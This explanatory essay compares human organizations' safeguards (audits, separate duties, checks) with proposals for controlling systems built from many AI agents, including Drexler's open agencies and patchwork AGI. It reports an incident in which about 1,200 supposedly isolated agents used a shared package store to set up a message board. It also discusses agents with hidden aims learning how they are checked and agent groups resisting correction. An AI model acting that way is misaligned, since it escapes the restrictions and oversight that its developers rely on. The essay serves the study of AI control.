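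Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which does not prove a crime. Punishment was also mild unless the village head had something to lose. Where he faced an election within two years, Olken estimated that audits cut missing spending to about 6 per cent. Some of the corruption also changed form, since project officials in the audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not check who had been hired.

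Olken also tried asking villagers to do the monitoring. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money by about 40 per cent. This reduced missing wages, which particular workers could claim, but not missing materials, whose loss was spread over the whole village. As in the team that shares its output equally, no villager gained enough from a better road to make checking the materials worthwhile. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schoolchildren carried them home. When neighbourhood heads distributed the forms, they apparently favoured people who would comment favourably on the project.

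An audit cost $335 per village, just under 4 per cent of the budget, and reduced theft by about $468. Including the cost of raising taxes, villagers' time and the longer life of a thicker road gives a net benefit of about $250 per village, though this figure rests on assumptions about how quickly thin roads wear out. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the $335 is the cost of monitoring and the fifth that still went missing is the residual loss. Olken warned that the effect might not last, because villages that meet the same auditors every year may learn to bribe them.

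### Organizations that cope with members they cannot trust

These failures can also support the argument from organizations. Even where an audit was unlikely, more than 70 per cent of the villages' money could be accounted for, and the villages got their roads. Banks let clerks handle cash, and armies give weapons to young men they hardly know. If such organizations usually do their jobs, a whole can be more reliable than its parts, and engineers who are unsure of an AI component's goals might use the same safeguards, such as audits, separate duties and second signatures.

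That is a fair inference from an existence proof, but the organizations it draws on have three advantages that their safeguards rely on.

Monitoring works partly because members and the people who watch them have similar abilities. An auditor can read a ledger about as well as the person who wrote it, and an engineer who digs up part of a village road can tell that rocks are missing, however clever the village head is. Monitoring works much less well where there is a large gap in expertise. The American financier Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud for many years, although his regulator had received repeated complaints and examined his business more than once. The regulator's inspector general later blamed inexperienced examiners and a failure to check with outsiders whether Madoff's trades had taken place. The examiners were intelligent enough, but they did not know which simple check would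 have exposed the fraud.

People also have something to lose. Most employees value their wages, reputation and freedom, and the threat of an audit worked best on village heads who wanted to be re-elected. It would have had little effect on an official who was about to emigrate.

People seldom conspire in large numbers. Deceiving a bank with separate duties and outside auditors usually takes several people, although staff at Wells Fargo could each open false accounts alone. Suppose each conspirator independently has a 2 per cent chance of talking in a given year. Five people then have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret for the year (0.98^5), while two hundred have less than a 2 per cent chance (0.98^200). Members' private interests also make conspiracies harder to sustain, because a conspirator can often gain by betraying the others. Competition authorities exploit this by sparing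 the first member of a price-fixing ring who confesses.

Even rare failures to control members can matter a great deal, as armies show. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups around the world between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Plotters in an army have weapons, a chain of command and often a shared grievance. Some countries have avoided coups for centuries, so organizations can control even armed members, but countries that have had coups used much the same ranks, oaths and courts martial.

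The safeguards of human organizations are good evidence about systems whose parts are no more capable than their overseers, care about what the overseers can take away, and do not easily act together. They are much weaker evidence about a system that fails any of these conditions.

### If everyone wanted the same thing

Some of these difficulties would disappear if members shared the organization's goal. If each of the ten people in Holmstrom's team cared about the total gain instead of his own share, each would choose an effort of 1 and there would be no loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when principal and agent have the same objective, they can reach the best possible outcome without incentive pay.

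Wei Dai doubted that copies of one person would suffer from the troubles of human institutions, because economic theories trace inefficiency to differing interests. A monopolist, for example, sells too little because he cares about his profit and not about the customers he turns away. If he cared equally about both, he would sell to anyone who valued the product more than it cost to make. Dai argued that without conflicting interests it would even be puzzling that large hierarchical firms exist, since everybody could be an independent contractor. He allowed that the theories might be wrong, but wanted a reason to think so.

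John Wentworth had drawn the opposite lesson from the same literature. Economists usually treat credit for results as an incentive, but he argued that its main use may be to show people which work was valuable. A participant in the discussion described colleagues with closely matching aims who sometimes named a price for a favour, such as staying late for a meeting. The price often revealed a burden that the person asking had not imagined. Dai accepted the point but added that people with different interests would also exaggerate their prices, so some worthwhile trades would fail.

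At least one well-known theory explains hierarchy without assuming any conflict of interest. In Garicano's account, firms pass hard problems upward because teaching everyone to solve them would be wasteful, and this would be true even if every worker were devoted to the firm. The theory explains why people would form a hierarchy, but not why they would all be employed by the same firm.

Wentworth's other argument is that persuasive messages can rise through a hierarchy whether or not they are true. In a very large tree of helpers, each answers a small question and reports to the helper above. A helper far down might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the reply is persuasive, the next helper passes it on. Even if every helper is honest, the messages that reach the top are the ones that helpers felt compelled to repeat.

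Passing reports up a hierarchy can quickly raise the share that are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each write a report, and each report has a one in a hundred chance of being wrong but so striking that managers always choose it over a sound one. Each manager reads ten reports and sends one upward. The chance that a manager sends up a wrong report is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent, at the first level and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, at the second. The person at the top, who receives ten reports selected from the original 1,000, is almost certain to get a wrong one.

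If every manager checks the reports and catches nine wrong ones in ten, the chance of a wrong report stays at about 1 per cent at every level. So checking can solve the problem, but only if it catches enough errors to make up for the number of reports each manager reads. Wentworth doubted that the spare labour Dai expected in a huge tree would help much, because designing good checks is hard. He also thought that people reflexively hide evidence against their own answers, even when they have nothing to gain.

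### The theory of teams

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as a group whose members have the same interests but different information, and who each control a different decision. The members agree in advance on a rule for what each will do given what he sees. Marschak and Radner studied which rules are best, and how much better the team would do if its members knew more about what the others see.

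Suppose a small workshop has two salespeople. The first order each week costs 10 to make, and a second costs 30 because it requires overtime. Each salesperson receives one offer a week, equally likely to be 16 or 28, and must accept or refuse it.

| Arrangement | What the salespeople do | Average weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on each order, no communication | Both accept everything | 4, before commission |
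| Shared goal, no communication | Each accepts only an offer of 28 | 13 |
| Shared goal, free communication | They accept only the better offer | 15 |

When members work on commission, the workshop takes in 44 on average from the two orders and spends 40, for a profit of 4. If they share a goal but can't communicate, the best rule they can agree on in advance is to accept only offers of 28. A quarter of the weeks bring two such offers and a profit of 56 − 40 = 16, half bring one and a profit of 18, and a quarter bring none and no profit, so the average is 13. If they can also talk, the profit is 18 whenever at least one offer is 28, which happens three-quarters of the time, and 6 otherwise, for an average of 15.

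The rise from 4 to 13 supports Dai, because the conflict of interest costs much more here than the lack of communication, and the owner could remove the conflict by paying both salespeople a share of the profit. The remaining gap of 2 supports Wentworth, because it remains even when the salespeople want the same thing. They can close it only by talking, which isn't worthwhile if a phone call costs more than 2. The sizes of these losses depend on the numbers chosen for the example, so the theory shows that both kinds of loss exist but not which is larger in real firms.

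Organizations whose members have conflicting interests behave differently from teams whose members share the same goals. Free extra information can never hurt a team that uses the best rules, because its members can always ignore it. It can hurt a great deal when members' interests conflict. For example, if Olken had told the village officials where the engineers would dig, the officials could have put all the rocks there.

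Even when members share a goal, the best rules for them to follow can be hard to find. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen described a problem with only two decisions, made one after the other by people with the same objective. The first person can spend effort to make the situation easier for the second to read, but the second can observe the result only imprecisely. Mathematicians have since found very good approximate solutions, but nobody has found the exact best solution.

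Team theory assumes that members draw the right conclusions from what they are told, so it does not cover Wentworth's persuasive but wrong messages. A perfect reasoner who knew that striking reports were often wrong would discount them. Persuasive but wrong messages can mislead members who lack the time or ability to check them, even if everyone's goals are identical. Ord's estimates for teams of AI agents also suggest that copies of one model lose a good deal of speed when they work together, though nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

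In 2009 the economists Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti tried to separate the causes of waste in Italian public bodies by comparing what they paid for standard goods such as paper and desktop computers. Some paid far more than others for the same thing. The economists estimated that 83 per cent of the waste brought no benefit to the official responsible, which leaves 17 per cent for bribes and favours. This is weaker evidence for Wentworth than it looks, because the larger share includes waste by officials who had no reason to care what the goods cost. An official who does not bother to look for a lower price takes no bribe, but his interests still differ from the taxpayers'.

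## What carries over to systems built from AI models

AI agents do not have salaries or careers to protect, so a team of them should avoid some of the waste in Italian public offices. In other ways, agents compare badly with employees. The table lists six differences and how each affects the analogy between firms and AI systems.

| | Human members | AI parts | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
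| Copying | Training an expert takes years, and nobody can duplicate her | Developers can copy a model together with everything in its memory | Stronger for ability, weaker for safety, because every copy has the same flaws |
| Speed | Members and overseers work at a similar pace | A model can take in several books in seconds | Stronger for ability, weaker for safety, because people cannot check the work as fast as agents do it |
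| Shared weights | Colleagues have different training and blind spots | Copies have identical parameters and tend to make the same mistakes | Weaker for both |
| Working state | People pass on summaries and leave out what they cannot describe | One copy can give another its entire working memory | Stronger for ability. For safety, it depends on whether people can read what passes between agents |
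| Career interests | Members want pay, promotion and an easy life | Nobody has given them any | Stronger for ability. For safety, this removes a motive for fraud but also the threat of dismissal |
| Goals | Mostly familiar | Uncertain, because training may produce goals that nobody intended | Little effect on ability, weaker for safety |

Copies of an AI model that share their whole working state should lose less at each handoff than people do. In *From AGI to ASI*, Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect this to reduce the need for layers of management, since an artificial chief executive could more or less talk to every employee. But the agents still have to process what they receive. If 100 agents each write 1,000 words of notes and read everybody else's, each reads 99,000 words and the team reads 9.9 million. That reading costs money, so even a team of perfect copies has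 a reason to limit what each member sees.

Shared errors are a bigger problem for teams that rely on checking. Suppose a reviewer misses one flaw in ten. Three reviewers who make their mistakes independently would all miss a given flaw only one time in a thousand. Suppose instead that the reviewers are copies of one model, and half the flaws it misses are of a kind it never notices. Three copies would then miss slightly more than 5 per cent of flaws, about fifty times as many, and a hundred copies would still miss 5 per cent. Using models from different developers should help, though they are trained on much of the same text and probably share some blind spots.

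Drexler's view of what AI systems want is more optimistic than the one in the table. In AI Prospects he argues that people expect intelligent things to care about survival because evolution shaped every intelligence they have met. Developers select models for doing tasks well, not for surviving. This is a good reason not to assume that AI has human drives, but it does not rule out inner misalignment in a particular model. Drexler accepts that a system with a persistent, unlimited goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself, but he thinks developers can avoid building such systems.

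### Open agencies

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes how developers might organize AI systems so that less depends on any one system's goals. It contrasts this with a single agent that holds the goal, makes the plan and acts on it, perhaps without anyone seeing the plan.

Suppose a town wants protection from floods. Officials write down the goal and the budget, and several models each propose plans. Other models look for faults, such as a dam that would flood a neighbouring village. The officials use these criticisms to choose one plan. Separate systems then carry out limited tasks, such as ordering pumps, each with its own budget and deadline. Other systems monitor the results, and the officials revise the plan if the river does something unexpected.

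Drexler has no objection to a single agent that drives a car or plays a board game, since one person could do either and the decisions come quickly. Building a factory or developing a drug requires many skills over a long period, and he still thinks using a single black box for such work would have no advantage.

His model specifies the roles and how they relate, but not what fills them, which is why he warned against concluding that competence is divided just because labour is divided. The systems that draft the flood plans and order the pumps could each be the most capable model in the world. In practice some roles would need a very capable model, because limited minds fail at tasks like planning for a river that nobody has tried to control before.

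An open agency therefore still has a learned core made of large, opaque models. It might contain five of them, or one that plays five roles under different instructions. Drexler offers a way to use such models without having to trust any one of them. This depends on plans that people can read, limited tasks, and independent checks.

### Plans, limits and checks

In an open agency, a model has to output its plan so that other components can carry it out. Drexler thinks that people can usually read such a plan too, and that they should reject one that is badly explained. This is an advantage over a plan that exists only as numbers inside a model, but a reader may still be unable to tell what a plan is for. A clause that gives a contractor remote control of every pump could be worded the same way whether it was meant for maintenance or sabotage.

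Drexler's own forecast makes this protection look less secure. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he predicts that models will stop exchanging text and instead pass each other lists of numbers that represent meanings directly. This would be faster and lose less information, but an auditor could not read the messages. Developers could insist on text wherever one role hands work to another, but they would give up some of that speed, and a competitor might choose not to.

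Limits on tasks are meant to remove the motive for seeking power. An agent that has to order pumps by June for a fixed sum gains little from controlling the town's finances. A commenter on Drexler's post objected that an agency as a whole could still face strong pressure to get a larger budget, even if each member was mostly well behaved. Another commenter replied that logs would expose dishonest agents and people would stop using them. The first answered that he was assuming honest agents and asking about the whole system. His argument was the stronger one, since money can shift toward charities that campaign for it without any charity lying.

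As for checks, Drexler argues in *AI Prospects* that collusion is unlikely among systems that compete with and criticise one another, especially if developers train them differently and restrict their communication. Such restrictions can fail, as they did in the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *Organizing Intelligence* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test found a shared store of software packages and used it to set up a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would be scored. The case does not refute Drexler, because these agents had no rivals or critics among them, but it shows that designers can be wrong about which components can communicate.

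### The case for many specialists

Checks would be more independent if the components were different models. Drexler thinks economics favours this. The computing needed to train a model rises roughly with its size multiplied by the amount of text it learns from, and the best amount of text rises in proportion to size. Training a model a tenth as large therefore takes about a hundredth as much computing. By the arithmetic in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, the computing budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Together, the 100 models would have ten times as many parameters as the large one, and the 10,000 would have a hundred times as many. The smaller models would also be much cheaper to run.

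The gain in knowledge would be smaller than the gain in parameters, because the models would have to learn many of the same things. Suppose each of the 100 models needs 40 billion parameters for language, arithmetic and common sense. That leaves 10 billion for its speciality, or 1,000 billion across all of them. The large model has to learn the basics only once, which leaves it 460 billion. The specialists would therefore hold about twice as much specialised knowledge as the large model, despite having ten times as many parameters. The models with 5 billion parameters would have none left for a speciality.

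Drexler acknowledges that somebody also has to decide where specialisation makes sense, collect the training data, and get the models to work together. He attributes the limited results so far to this extra work, which he expects AI assistance to reduce. His examples include Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

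Biomni needs a general model to choose among its narrow tools. Drexler treats this as a principle, writing that generality itself becomes a speciality. In his account, large models would interpret requests, keep track of the whole job and decide which specialist to call. He thinks such an orchestrator needs to know what to ask more than it needs the answers, so developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of its training. But he warns that an orchestrator with modest abilities of its own could direct enormous resources.

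His argument supports using many narrow components, but not the limited-mind claim, since a general model still directs the narrow ones, as de Prony directed his adders. The predicted specialisation also hasn't gone very far. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial, because developers typically give one general model different instructions for each role. They attribute much of the benefit of such teams to parallel work, and consider it an open question how much copies of the same model can gain by working together.

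### Assembled intelligence as a danger

Drexler presents assembly as a way to keep powerful AI under control, but others have seen it as a route to AI that nobody controls. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the term "collective superintelligence". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* defines this as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, such a system is especially good at tasks that divide into parallel parts, and adding more intellects or organizing them better would improve it.

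No existing firm is a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, he reserved the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups, although corporations come closer to it than to the other kinds of superintelligence he described.

The patchwork AGI hypothesis brings the idea closer to existing technology. *Distributional AGI Safety*, the paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind that proposed it, describes several agents writing a financial report. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them can produce the report alone, but they may differ only in their tools. If the agent that assigns the work also had a search engine and could run code, it might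 not need the others. The example therefore shows how to combine agents with limited access to information and tools, but it is little evidence that agents with limited ability can be combined.

Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a patchwork of agents that nobody designed. Companies connect agents through common communication standards and choose a cheap specialist over an expensive general model whenever it is good enough. General ability might then build up gradually, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. Developers would have no single model to test before release, and perhaps no clear moment when the network became generally capable. The researchers suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across many subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

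Tomašev and colleagues also think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could set rules for the transactions between agents without understanding what goes on inside each agent. An agent might have to deposit money that it would lose if it broke the rules, and automatic circuit breakers could halt trading among agents, as they do on stock exchanges. They acknowledge that somebody has to run the central system that enforces the rules, and that powerful people or the patchwork itself might capture it.

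Genewein and colleagues consider what could happen if the members were already AGIs. Their standard for superintelligence is reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. One of their routes to it is through "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, which might have "representational and motivational states distinct from their constituents". This applies List and Pettit's theory of group agency to machines. If they are right, testing every member of such a corporation would not reveal its goals. So far the support is mostly theoretical, since the AI consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied lost an ethical limit but did not clearly acquire an aim of their own.

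### AI firms without a best size

Human firms eventually stop gaining from growth, which limits how powerful any one of them becomes. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg ask whether AI firms would face the same limit. They distinguish four regimes by how good AI is at tasks and at coordination, which they measure by y∗. Their example has fourteen people (coders, writers and coordinators), a large market that can absorb any quantity, and a small market where demand runs out.

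| Regime | Skill at tasks | Coordination | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not better than the best person at every task | y∗ below 1 | The best AI firm has about seven copies. Everyone keeps a job, but wages fall |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than every person at every task | y∗ no higher than 1 | The best AI firm still has about seven copies. Human coordinators earn more than coders and writers |
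| Supercooperative AI | Not better than the best person at every task | y∗ above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than every person at every task | y∗ above 1 and better than every person | One giant AI firm supplies the large market. Coders and writers find work in the small one, but coordinators do not |

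The threshold at y∗ = 1 follows from the paper's formula for output per worker. Once a team is large, further growth mostly increases both the benefit of building on colleagues' work and the strain on attention. With y∗ at 0.75, the human level in the example, doubling a large team lowers output per worker by about 16 per cent. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel. At 1.1, each doubling raises output per worker by about 7 per cent, however large the team becomes.

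Imas, Koh and Legg give three reasons why people stay below the threshold. Human attention and memory are finite, much knowledge is tacit and gets lost in handoffs, and people have private career interests. Copies of one model could avoid the last two problems because they can pass on their complete working state and pursue a common objective. Attention would limit them less, but they would still have to read one another's messages.

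Today's agents seem to be well below the threshold. In the formula, the output of a very large team grows roughly as the number of workers raised to the power y∗, so y∗ means much the same as λ, which Ord estimated to be well below 1 for teams of AI agents. The comparison is loose, because his estimates rest on little data and the formula is an illustration. Imas, Koh and Legg treat whether AI will cross the threshold as an empirical question.

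If AI did cross it, even a small advantage could be decisive. With an exponent of 1.1, a firm with half the output of its rival would have unit costs about 6.5 per cent higher. In the model, this difference concentrates nearly all of a large market's production in one firm. That firm could have millions of members and still lack the variety that Drexler's checks require, since its workers and auditors might be copies of one AI model. Tomašev and colleagues propose measures against monopoly partly because a dominant group of agents could use its resources to resist correction.

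### One strong agent or separate roles

To save money, developers may also give up separate roles long before any threshold. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares a single agent with teams in which a main agent delegates parts of a programming job to other agents. At equal cost, the single agent did better over most of the cost range. On one set of tasks with a budget of $2, it scored 62.6, compared with 36.2 for a team whose helpers reasoned less thoroughly. A team with helpers as strong as its main agent scored 2.9 points higher than the single agent but cost 3.83 times as much, and the margin of error ran from 3.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher. The main benefit of a team was speed. On another set of tasks, teams reached 80 per cent of the single agent's final score in 10 minutes, while the single agent took 15.

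A customer who is not in a hurry would therefore usually choose the single agent. An open agency uses even more computing, because it also produces rival plans and runs critics. A commenter who defended the idea on Drexler's post guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much computing.

Separate roles can still be worthwhile because they give outsiders some control. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) cites the example of a courtroom, which works because the judge, attorneys and jury have well-defined roles, whoever fills them. The paper suggests that AI systems in one branch of government could check those in another, and that a labour department's system could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

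The same researchers also found that models which reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek-R1, produce something like a debate among several viewpoints. Strengthening this internal debate made the answers more accurate. This makes separate roles look less necessary, because a single agent may get some of the benefit of a critic on its own. But an internal critic gives outsiders no protection, because nobody else can appoint it, question it separately or replace it.

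Whether a separate check pays for itself depends on who bears the cost of mistakes. Suppose an agent does a job for $5, and one job in a thousand causes $20,000 of damage. The expected damage is $20 a job, so an independent check that costs $5 and catches half of the harmful cases prevents $10 of expected damage. But if the damage falls on strangers, the company running the agent saves nothing and has a reason to skip the check. Tomašev and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which careful agents lose business because they are slower and more expensive. They propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but acknowledge that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate.

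A company that wants separate roles still has to decide what to separate. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, agents with narrow jobs often ignored ethical limits that a single agent with the whole problem in view respected. This suggests restricting what agents may do more than what they know. In the flood example, the agent that orders the pumps could see the entire plan and all the objections to it, but could only place orders within its budget. However, an agent with hidden aims would also learn more this way, including how the others check its work. The right choice depends on whether the agents have bad goals or merely narrow instructions, and developers cannot yet reliably tell which.
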